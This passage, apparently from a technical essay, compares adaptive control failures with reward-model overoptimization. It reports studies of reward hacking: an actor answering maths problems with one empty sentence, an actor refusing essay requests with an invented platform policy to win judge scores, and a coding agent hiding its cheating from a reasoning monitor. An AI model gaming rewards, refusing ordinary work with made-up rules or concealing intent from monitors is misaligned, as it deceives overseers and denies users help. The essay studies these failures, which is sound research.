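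For a cubic with positive coefficients, this holds exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here that means $0.21 \times 1.2 > 0.01(1+K)$, or $K < 24.2$.

| Gain | Time constant on the model | Behaviour of the real plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 s | Settles without oscillating |
| 10 | 0.09 s | Oscillates, with a decay time constant of 0.61 s |
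| 24.2 | 0.04 s | Oscillates forever |
| 30 | 0.03 s | Oscillations double about every 1.4 s |

The plant becomes unstable because of how it responds to fast signals. At about 11 radians per second, its output lags the input by half a cycle, so each correction arrives after the error has changed sign and makes the error larger. The plant also shrinks signals at this frequency by a factor of 24.2, which a gain of 24.2 exactly offsets. The model's output never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle, so the model doesn't predict the instability.

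Zang and colleagues use a condition that shows when a model error matters. For a stable plant and model, a controller $C$ that is stable on the model is also stable on the plant if, at every frequency,

$$\left|\frac{P - \hat P}{\hat P}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{\hat P C}{1 + \hat P C}\right| < 1$$

The first factor is the relative error of the model. The second measures how strongly the designed loop responds at that frequency. In the example, the relative error exceeds 100% above 7 radians per second. With a gain of 1, the loop hardly responds to such fast signals, and the product at 11 radians per second is only 0.10. With a gain of 24.2, the product at that frequency reaches 1. Similarly, the policy gradient weights the critic's error on each answer by how often the policy gives that answer.

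In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) draws the general lesson that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A controller change that improves performance in the model can therefore make the real plant unstable.

### Why fitting and design have to alternate

A more accurate model would help, but a simple model cannot be accurate at every frequency, and the controller determines which frequencies matter. *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* (Gevers, 2001) points out that a model can have a huge error in its response to constant inputs and still lead to an excellent controller. The model needs to be accurate around the frequency where the new closed loop stops following its commands.

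Schrama turned this into an argument for alternating between the two tasks, in a paper in Bosgra and Van den Hof's collection *Selected Topics in Identification, Modelling and Control* (1992). Let $\|T(P,C)\|$ measure how badly controller $C$ performs on plant $P$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|T(P,C)\| \;\le\; \|T(\hat P,C)\| + \|T(P,C) - T(\hat P,C)\|$$

Designing the controller reduces the first term on the right, the cost in the designed loop. Fitting the model should reduce the second term, the difference between the two loops. But the second term depends on $C$, which does not exist until the design is finished. Schrama's solution is to run the current controller on the plant, refit the model to the resulting data, design a controller for slightly higher performance, and repeat.

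Schrama tested this on a simulated ninth-order plant, using fifth-order models. Over 19 rounds, the weight that set the controller's performance target rose from 1 to 9.2. The first model, fitted without a controller, matched the plant almost perfectly wherever the plant responded strongly. The last model matched it only at frequencies between 1 and 2 radians per second, and by the usual standards it was the worst of the models he compared. Yet the controller designed on it performed about as well as one designed on the plant itself. A controller designed on the first model with the final weight would have destabilized the plant.

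Zang and colleagues also alternate, and they use the measured mismatch to adjust each new design. Their controllers minimize the average squared output plus a penalty on the squared input. At each frequency, they compare the power of the real output's fluctuations with the power predicted for the designed loop. If the real power is four times the predicted power, both terms count four times as much at that frequency in the next design.

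These weights are meant to improve performance and do not guarantee stability, because they can produce strong control where the model is poor. The engineer therefore uses data from the current, stable loop to find how far off the model is at each frequency, then tests the stability condition for the new controller before applying it to the plant. The goal is to reach a good fixed controller in a few rounds rather than to keep adapting indefinitely.

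Alternating between fitting and design does not guarantee the best controller. Zang and colleagues describe an idealized version in which both steps minimize the same criterion, so neither can make it worse. But that version requires knowing the exact difference between the model and the unknown plant. In the practical version, each refit holds the controller fixed and does not account for the fact that a new model will lead to a new controller and therefore new data. Gevers reports that such schemes do not generally converge to the lowest achievable value of the control criterion. In practice, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, and divergence typically occurred only when engineers kept iterating after that.

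This analysis led to a method that drops the model altogether. Iterative feedback tuning estimates the gradient of the achieved cost from experiments on the real plant. For the proportional controller above, without noise, differentiating the closed-loop response gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial K} = \frac{1}{K}\,T\,(r - y), \qquad T = \frac{PK}{1+PK}$$

Here $T$ turns a command into the plant's output. The engineer records the error $r - y$ during normal operation, feeds it back into the loop as a command, and divides the resulting output by $K$. Under reasonable conditions, the controller's parameters converge to a point where the gradient of the achieved cost is zero, as long as every controller along the way is stable.

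Gevers describes how the chemical company Solvay used this method to control the temperature in a distillation column. The measured value of the cost function rose from 0.80 to 1.00 in the second round, when an abnormal disturbance occurred, and fell to 0.14 by the sixth. The method avoids the critic's errors only because it measures the outcome that matters, as does a policy-gradient method that uses actual returns.

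### The MIT rule and its successors

Adaptive controllers adjust themselves continuously while they run, so it might seem that they could never go far wrong. Their history suggests otherwise. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field back to the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft needed autopilots that could cope with a wide range of flight conditions. One early method, the MIT rule, compares the plant's output with the output of a reference model that behaves as the designer wants. It then changes a controller parameter $\theta$ to reduce the squared error:

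$$\dot\theta = -k\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}$$

The rule can become unstable if there is too much lag between a change in the parameter and its effect on the error. Suppose the plant is the real one from the gain example, multiplied by an unknown constant whose true value is 1. The controller multiplies a constant command $r$ by $\theta$, and the reference output is what the plant would give with $\theta = 1$. Once the reference output has settled, the rule becomes

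$$\dot\theta = -k\,r^2\,P(s)\,(\theta - 1)$$

A stability test like the one above shows that $\theta$ converges to 1 only if $kr^2$ is below about 5.5. With $k = 1$, the rule works for a command of $r = 2$ but fails for $r = 2.5$, because a larger command makes the rule adapt faster.

In the 1960s, researchers began to derive adaptation rules from Lyapunov functions instead. A Lyapunov function measures the total error in the system, and the designer chooses the rule so that this total never increases. In the simplest case, the tracking error $e$ and the parameter error $\phi$ obey

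$$\dot e = -a e + \phi w, \qquad \dot\phi = -\gamma\, e\, w$$

where $w$ is a measured signal and $a$ and $\gamma$ are positive. Take $V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \phi^2/(2\gamma)$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = -a e^2 + e\phi w - e\phi w = -a e^2 \le 0$$

Neither error can therefore grow without limit. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) gives the general theorem, under which $e$ also goes to zero if $w$ stays bounded. The theorem does not guarantee that $\phi$ goes to zero, so the controller can track its target perfectly with the wrong parameters.

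The proof also holds only if the error equation is exact. With a disturbance $d$ in the first equation, $\dot V$ becomes $-ae^2 + ed$, which can be positive whenever $|e|$ is smaller than $|d|/a$. The tracking error can then stay small while the parameter error keeps growing.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Researchers had proved many adaptive controllers stable by 1980, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic structure of the plant. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues argued that none of the algorithms they examined could be used with confidence, because every real plant has fast dynamics that the model leaves out. Their 1983 paper, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, corrected errors in the original simulations and reached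 the same conclusion.

The plant and the reference model were

$$P(s) = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}, \qquad M(s) = \frac{3}{s+3}$$

The designer knows only about the first factor of the plant. The controller is $u = k_r r + k_y y$, and a Lyapunov-based rule adapts both gains. If the first factor were the whole plant, gains of $k_r = 1.5$ and $k_y = -1$ would make the closed loop match the reference model exactly. The simulations started nearby, at 1.14 and −0.65, where the loop is stable if the gains are held fixed.

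The command that destabilized the system was

$$r(t) = 0.3 + 1.85 \sin(16.1t)$$

At 16.1 radians per second, the output of the closed loop with the initial gains lagged the command by 180 degrees. The adaptation therefore reinforced the error at that frequency, and the oscillation grew until the system became unstable. With a slower command, $0.3 + 2\sin(8t)$, the lag was 133 degrees and the system remained stable.

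A small disturbance caused a slower failure. With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of $0.5\sin(8t)$ added to the output, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but $k_y$ kept drifting until the controller became unstable. For this plant, a fixed controller loses stability when $k_y$ falls below about −17. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. Halving that disturbance makes the failure take four times as long but does not prevent it.

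A fixed linear controller doesn't have this problem, because a bounded disturbance cannot make a stable linear loop unstable. Here the adaptation caused the instability.

### Bursting and persistent excitation

The drift occurs because the plant's signals contain too little information about some of the parameters. Suppose the measured output is $z = w^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the unknown parameters and $w$ is the vector of signals that multiply them. The signals are persistently exciting if there are positive numbers $T$, $k_a$ and $k_b$ such that

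$$k_a I \;\le\; \int_t^{t+T} w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^\top d\tau \;\le\; k_b I \qquad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

The left-hand inequality means that in every time window of length $T$, the signals have at least a fixed amount of energy in every direction of parameter space. The right-hand one rules out unbounded signals. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $w = (\sin t, -\sin t)$. The output is then $(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\sin t$, which determines the difference between the two parameters but not their sum. In such cases, an estimator can learn only the parts of $\theta$ that the signals excite.

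Without enough excitation, an adaptive system can run for a long time with small errors and then suddenly make large ones, a failure called bursting. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause it. A one-parameter version of the construction has an output equal to the input $w$ times a parameter whose true value is 1, plus a disturbance of 0.01. If $w$ stays at 0.0025 for a long time, the measured output is 0.0025 × 1 + 0.01 = 0.0125, which is exactly what a parameter of 5 would give without a disturbance. An estimator that fits the data perfectly therefore converges to 5, and its predictions match the output while $w$ stays at 0.0025. When $w$ rises to 1, the predicted output is wrong by about 4, or 400 times the disturbance.

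A smaller disturbance produces a burst of about the same size if $w$ is smaller too. The size of the burst depends on how wrong the parameter can become and how large $w$ later gets. The new data correct the estimate after the burst, but another quiet period can make it wrong again. Tsakalis shows that the problem affects any estimator that converges to the right answer on exact, persistently exciting data, so no update rule of this kind can remove it.

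Engineers have developed several remedies:

| Remedy | What it does | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Stops adapting while a disturbance could explain the error | Bounded parameters and, for a plant that doesn't change, a limit on the eventual peak error | No such limit if the plant slowly changes |
| Projection | Moves estimates back into a range known to contain the truth | Estimates stay in the range | Bursts can be as large as the range allows |
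| Leakage | Constantly pulls estimates towards a preset value | Bounded signals and a small average error when disturbances are small | Bursts, and a pull away from correct estimates |
| Added excitation | Varies the input enough to reveal every parameter | Estimates close to the truth when disturbances are small enough | The extra signals disturb the plant |

In the example, a dead zone of 0.01 would have prevented the burst. An estimator that started at the true value would have had an error of exactly 0.01, so it would not have updated its estimate. But if the plant's parameter had moved from 1 to 5 during the quiet period, the dead zone would also have kept the estimator from tracking most of that change. Tsakalis notes that the guarantees for modified rules usually concern average error, which can be small even when occasional bursts are large.

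Adding excitation supplies the missing information, but it makes the controller worse at its main job while the test signals last. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to Feldbaum's 1960 work on dual control. In Feldbaum's account, a good controller has to combine probing to improve the model with caution to protect the plant while the model is uncertain. Calculating the best mixture is rarely practical because, as Bernhardsson and Åström explain in their lecture *Adaptive Control*, the controller would have to track a probability distribution over both the plant's state and its parameters.

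### Stability proofs for neural actor-critic controllers

Later researchers combined Lyapunov methods with neural actors and critics. In *Online actor–critic algorithm to solve the continuous-time infinite horizon optimal control problem*, Vamvoudakis and Lewis (2010) train both networks at once while the controller runs. They prove that the plant remains stable during learning and that the controller approaches the optimal one.

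Like the earlier actor-critic convergence proofs, this one takes the cost function as given. It also assumes that the designer knows the plant's dynamics and that the signals are persistently exciting. In *Asymptotically-Stable Adaptive-Optimal Control Algorithm with Saturating Actuators and Relaxed Persistence of Excitation*, Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha weaken the excitation assumption but still require known dynamics. Their critic learns from stored data as well as current data, so the signals do not have to keep exciting every direction after the system settles.

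Policies trained in simulation often do badly on real hardware because the simulator is inexact. Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues keep the policy fixed and add an adaptive controller that makes the real system behave more like the simulated one. This keeps the policy within the range where it is valid. They test the method in simulation on a quadrotor landing on a moving platform.

### How far the comparison with reward models goes

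The gain $K$ corresponds to how hard the actor optimizes. In the three-answer example, tilting the policy too far towards the frozen reward model's scores lowered the true reward. The learned scores do not show where that decline begins, just as $1/(s+1)$ does not show the gain limit of 24.2.

Schrama's experiment also matches the evidence on held-out accuracy. The model that worked best for control had the worst overall fit to the plant. Similarly, Bakshi and Bose's robot scorers could do well on held-out comparisons but badly on the planner's own candidates. In both cases, a general test of fit counted situations that did not matter for the optimized system.

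The excitation integral above plays the same role as the matrix of tested feature differences in Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method. A policy that has nearly settled on one kind of answer produces few informative comparisons. If it gives the good answer 99.9% of the time and the flattering one otherwise, only about 20 of 10,000 random pairs contain both. Developers who retrain a reward model on such pairs could see it drift, as an adaptive controller can in a quiet period. Freezing the reward model prevents this drift but also keeps it from learning from the few pairs that contain both answers.

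The comparison is weaker for untested inputs. A linear plant's response to sine waves determines its response to every other input, so a few well-chosen experiments can reveal a great deal about it. No similar law connects the true reward of one answer to that of another.

Adaptive control and language-model training differ most in what the system measures. At a gain of 30, the real plant's oscillations double every 1.4 seconds, and the controller's existing sensor will show them. Zang and colleagues' weights, iterative feedback tuning and dead zones all depend on such measurements. When a language model trains against a frozen reward model, the only measurement is the learned score, which includes the reward model's error. Control methods transfer more easily to tasks where a simulator or a test can record the true outcome during training.

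For this reason, a wrong reward model resembles a faulty sensor more than a faulty plant model. A thermostat whose thermometer reads 3 degrees too high will keep a room 3 degrees too cold. Even if the controller is stable and its model of the room is perfect, it can't correct the temperature by adapting to that thermometer's readings and would need a second thermometer to do so.

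## What experiments show when a learned reward is frozen

Experiments on frozen reward models provide the equivalent of a second thermometer, because researchers use tasks where they can measure the true reward but hide it from the actor. The basic test has four steps:

1. Train a reward model, usually on comparisons of an earlier agent's behaviour.
2. Freeze it.
3. Train an actor against it.
4. Measure the actor's true reward, such as its score in a video game.

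The result of training an actor against a frozen reward model means little without a comparison. A comparison with the actor before training shows whether training helped. A comparison with an agent that trained while the reward model was still learning shows how much freezing the reward model reduced performance. A comparison with an actor trained on the true reward separates problems caused by the reward model from those caused by the optimizer or the task. Few studies make all three comparisons.

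*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that a check for learned reward rising while true reward falls will miss exploits that were present from the start, as well as exploits that raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

### Early tests on Atari games

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. In one variation they collected all of them at the beginning, so the reward model was never trained on the agent's later behaviour. They averaged three runs per Atari game, each with 5,500 comparisons, and five runs per simulated robot task, each with 700. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so careless labeling can't explain the result.

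The agents did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept the ball in play through very long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues argue that the situations an agent visits change as it learns, so a predictor trained on early data captures only part of the true reward. An untrained agent loses most of its points, so the clips used to train the predictor probably showed many lost points and very few won points.

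In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games, using human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons per run. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the end of their best run and trained new agents on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

New agents trained with a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a reward model that was still learning, even though a finished model should make learning easier by giving the agent the benefit of every comparison from its first step. The new agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues plot one run for each of these three games, and in each run the learned reward climbed while the game score collapsed. They saw only temporary drops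 of this kind when the reward model was still learning, since new comparisons could lower the reward for an exploit once it became common.

The reward models appeared sound beforehand. The learned reward for Montezuma's Revenge tracked the game's score well on play by the agent that had trained with it, at least when a program made the comparisons.

All three failures were in the three games that the researchers had added because they are hard to explore. Agents in these games depended heavily on human demonstrations, which may have kept them on a narrow set of paths. The comparisons would then have covered little else. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used only one frozen reward model per game, so repeated runs show how reliably that model fails but not how often frozen reward models fail in general.

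### A better agent can leave behind a worse reward model

McKinney and colleagues devoted a paper to this test. In HalfCheetah, they gave every reward model 2,000 comparisons but varied the period over which they collected them, from 1 million to 8 million steps of the original agent's training. For each period, they produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each.

More training made the original agents better but the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because of the clips used in the comparisons. With 8 million steps, the original agent soon ran well, so most comparisons were between two good clips, whereas with 1 million steps the clips ranged from bad to good. A new agent starts out flailing, and a reward model trained mostly on good running may not correctly rank which kinds of flailing are closer to good running.

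These late data lacked bad play, unlike Christiano and colleagues' early data, which lacked good play. A frozen reward model has to guide the actor from its first behaviour to its last, while one that learns alongside the actor only has to judge the actor's current behaviour correctly. This second, weaker requirement is the tracking condition from the convergence proofs.

Agents can earn a low true reward because they exploit the learned reward or because they lack guidance. In the three Atari games, the learned reward rose, so the agents were exploiting it. If McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis is right, the HalfCheetah agents mainly lacked guidance. Starting from a competent policy, as language-model training does, could avoid that problem but wouldn't prevent exploitation.

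The HalfCheetah effect also did not appear in a simpler task, a grid of 100 cells with a reward in one corner. Training the original agent for longer did not noticeably harm the new agents, which did slightly better than the originals. Yet after 400,000 steps the learned reward was moving away from the true one, as measured by EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences known not to affect the best policy. McKinney and colleagues suggest that agents in such a small world either find the best policy or fail completely, which makes gradual harm unlikely.

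In the two-room grid, averaging five reward networks removed the failures in newly trained agents, but the original agents performed about the same with or without the ensemble. A developer who tested only the original agents, without training new ones, would have seen no reason to use an ensemble.

These 20 runs used a toy world and comparisons generated from the true reward. For language models, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that ensembles are more robust when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they share a pretrained model, although separately pretrained members still share some failures.

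### Training on step-by-step scores

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. It might seem harder to exploit because the actor has to satisfy it at every step. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. They used GRPO with two process reward models in turn and tracked how many final answers were correct.

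The first, from Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward was its estimate at the last step. During training the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above 3 or 4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems.

The second, from the developers of Qwen, checks for the first mistake in a solution. The reward was the lowest score it gave to any step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The actor had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistakes.

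To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained actor's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from wording. The other 57% did not necessarily come from better reasoning, since accuracy had barely changed.

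Tests without training had given different results for both models. Rephrasing existing solutions usually changed their scores by less than 0.1, although that test used a larger Skywork model. The researchers also searched for short strings of text that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. A 100-token string raised the small Skywork model's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The attack failed on the Qwen model, whose average score fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

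The actor nevertheless exploited the Qwen model faster in ordinary training than the attack did. The attack could only add text to a faulty solution, whereas the actor could leave the solution out.

The actor in this experiment could solve almost none of the problems before training, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Tiwari and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated each run, and they did not train a comparison actor on correct answers. Such an actor might also have learned little. The results show that a process reward can approach its maximum without any real improvement in the actor, but they do not show how much ability a stronger actor would lose.

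### Judges that evaluate well but train badly

Many recent reward models are language models that write out a verdict, some after reasoning at length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges that reason first do better on validation tests, but that their advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them. It calls this an "evaluator-rewarder gap".

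*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges fine-tuned to give a verdict immediately with judges trained by GRPO to think first. The thinking judges did better in static tests, but the immediate ones usually produced better actors, as rated by a separate "gold" judge. The exception was the smallest actor, with 0.6 billion parameters. When trained against a judge with 4 billion parameters, its rating peaked at 1048 with the thinking judge and 1013 with the immediate one. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Tests of one thinking judge at different stages of its training also showed that the best version for evaluating answers can differ from the best one for training an actor.

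Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta and Yale, seemed at first to find the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge to score answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges on those scores. They then trained three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, and used the gold judge to score the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

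The small judges' agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of what happened next. The table reports this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained actors |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate verdict | 0.878 | Rise, then fall sharply |
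| Same, with criteria written by the gold judge | 0.897 | Rise, then fall |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons first, trained by GRPO only | 0.851 | Fail to reach a high level |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons first, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Keep rising |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement in the table still led to exploitation. The two smaller judges differ in agreement by less than 0.01, yet only one led to high gold scores. Larger immediate-verdict judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either.

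These results may not conflict with the evaluator-rewarder gap. The thinking judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* learned to reason through GRPO, and Liu and colleagues' GRPO-only judges also trained actors badly. In the Meta experiments, reasoning helped when the small judge had copied the gold judge's reasoning, and it helped more when that reasoning was longer.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers of their most successful actor, they found that it had stopped helping users. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and cited a platform policy against writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the answer was over, a note praising the refusal, and the text of the policy, which it had invented to fit the request. All of the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected followed this pattern.

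The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the trick. The same actor did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which another model, GPT-4.1, compares answers. In creative writing, it beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, a higher win rate than that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5.

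The "true" reward in this experiment was therefore another judge that makes errors. A small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its errors, and an actor that exploits those errors would then fool both judges. The same concern applies to the gold ratings in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and to any study that measures true reward with a language model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which compares judges by how well they train models to answer medical and scientific questions, uses gpt-oss-120b itself as the final grader, but gives it specific criteria for each question, which may make the grader harder to fool.

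Other laboratories have reported related problems. McKinney and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic paper in which a reward model was worse at predicting human preferences among the answers it scored highest, which are the answers that training makes more common. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 OpenAI study of a monitor that reads a coding agent's reasoning to catch it cheating. The monitor worked well until its verdicts became part of the training signal. The agent could then learn to keep cheating while leaving its intentions out of its written reasoning.

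### One reward model that failed and held up

Luo and colleagues provide the strongest comparison because they trained robot actors both against Robometer, a frozen visual reward model, and on the simulator's own record of task completion. As the first section described, training against Robometer made a robot better at opening the right drawer but also more likely to open the wrong one. This happened in all five runs, which ended with 9.2 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures than five runs trained on the simulator's record (95% interval of about ±3.8 points). After three more runs for each reward, the difference was 8.3 points. A second visual reward model produced a similar increase.

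The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. In 120 attempts per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time. Policies trained in simulation against Robometer did so 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the true outcome.

In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy cube. With one arrangement of the cubes, training against Robometer raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. With the two cubes swapped, the same training eliminated wrong-cube stacks and raised success to 88%.

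The tilted policy from the section on misleading errors explains the difference. Let $c$ be a type of outcome, such as opening the wrong drawer, and $P_\tau(c)$ its probability after a tilt of strength $\tau$. Then

$$P_\tau(c) = P_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\tau \hat r} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\tau \hat r}]}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\tau}\log P_\tau(c)\Big|_{\tau=0} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]$$

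Under a weak tilt, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average, even if it scores lower than success. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32. Most attempts achieved nothing and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

In the stacking task, the starting policy chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes mostly made it stack the wrong one instead of the right one. In this task, wrong-cube stacks become more common with training if they score higher than right-cube stacks.

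| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object attempts | Average score of the attempts they compete with | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, corrected images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in the favoured position, Robometer | Below 0.73 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
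| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position, corrected images | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the robot had taken the cube from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was. This bias led the robot to learn to stack the decoy when the decoy was in that position. When the target was there instead, the bias favored the correct stack, so a developer who tested only that arrangement would have had little reason to doubt the reward model.

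In the rows with corrected images, the same frozen Robometer scored edited scenes. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position in the simulator, then rendered new images for Robometer to score. Moving the wrong object therefore earned nothing. In the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong-cube stacks. When the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything back, the failures returned.

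In all nine main studies, comparing average scores before training correctly predicted whether wrong-object outcomes would increase, and the researchers made seven of those predictions in advance. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, whereas one training run takes 5,040. But someone has to label the outcomes, and the starting policy has to produce the failure often enough to measure it.

### Other cases where a learned reward held up

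Ibarz and colleagues report that freezing the reward caused no large loss in six of their nine Atari games. Language-model studies also report successes, but some of the tests were weak. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a language-model judge scored answers against written criteria, and scores rose on both training and held-out questions. The rise on held-out questions shows that the actor did not merely memorize the training questions, but it can't rule out that the actor exploited the judge, because the same judge scored both sets. Liu and colleagues' actors also reached nearly the maximum score on new prompts when scored by the judge they had trained against.

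A better reason for confidence in that study is that the judge reads the passage containing the answer, while the actor gets only the question. The judge can therefore check facts that a judge without the passage would have to guess from style.

In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), one model writes a plan and a second model, the executor, uses it. Half of the reward comes from the results of execution. The other half is a learned reward model's score multiplied by a measure of how much the plan helped the executor, so a plan that reads well but doesn't help gets nothing from this half. The reward model had learned to tell good plans from deliberately damaged plans for the same problem. Training with this reward raised the success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 68.9% to 72.6%.

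When an off-the-shelf language model supplied the learned score instead, using the same written criteria, the success rate fell to 67.1%. That judge gave its top score to 573 of 600 sampled plans, so its scores barely distinguished them. The problem is low reward variance, not exploitation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures it directly as the share of GRPO groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

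The improvement on HumanEval is modest. Of the benchmark's 164 problems, the model solved six more than the starting model when it used the trained reward model, and three fewer when it used the off-the-shelf judge. On a stricter version of the benchmark, it solved more than the starting model with either one, by six and three problems respectively. The result is consistent with the robot experiments, in which a reward model became safer when the evidence it scored was harder to fake, but it is too small to show this on its own.

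How often frozen rewards fail is hard to estimate because most of these studies were designed to find failures. The Atari test is less selective, since Ibarz and colleagues applied it to all nine of their games and saw severe failures in three. But a reward model that holds up in one run might fail in a longer one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, so a run that stopped at step 500 would have looked like ordinary improvement. The scores then rose much faster, probably because the actors had learned to produce outputs that the judge overrated.

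## How far the actor can move from the reference policy

Training against a frozen reward model can improve an actor at first and make it worse later, so developers usually limit how far training moves the actor from the reference policy. To choose the limit, they need to know how true reward changes with distance from that policy and how much harm the reward model's errors could do at each distance.

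### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a design that many later studies copied. Collecting enough true scores from people would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. They used this "gold" model to rank 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these rankings. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

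They optimized by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold score tended to rise and then fall. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger $\beta$ makes the decline begin sooner. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

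| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With best-of-n, the gain peaks at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gain lasts until about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. One caption in the paper mislabels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score.

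Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000, or 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable, because its slope is infinite at zero, so it can't be right for very small movements.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy rose less than that of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

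At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher learned scores than those trained without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from the reference policy sooner, much as ending the run early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

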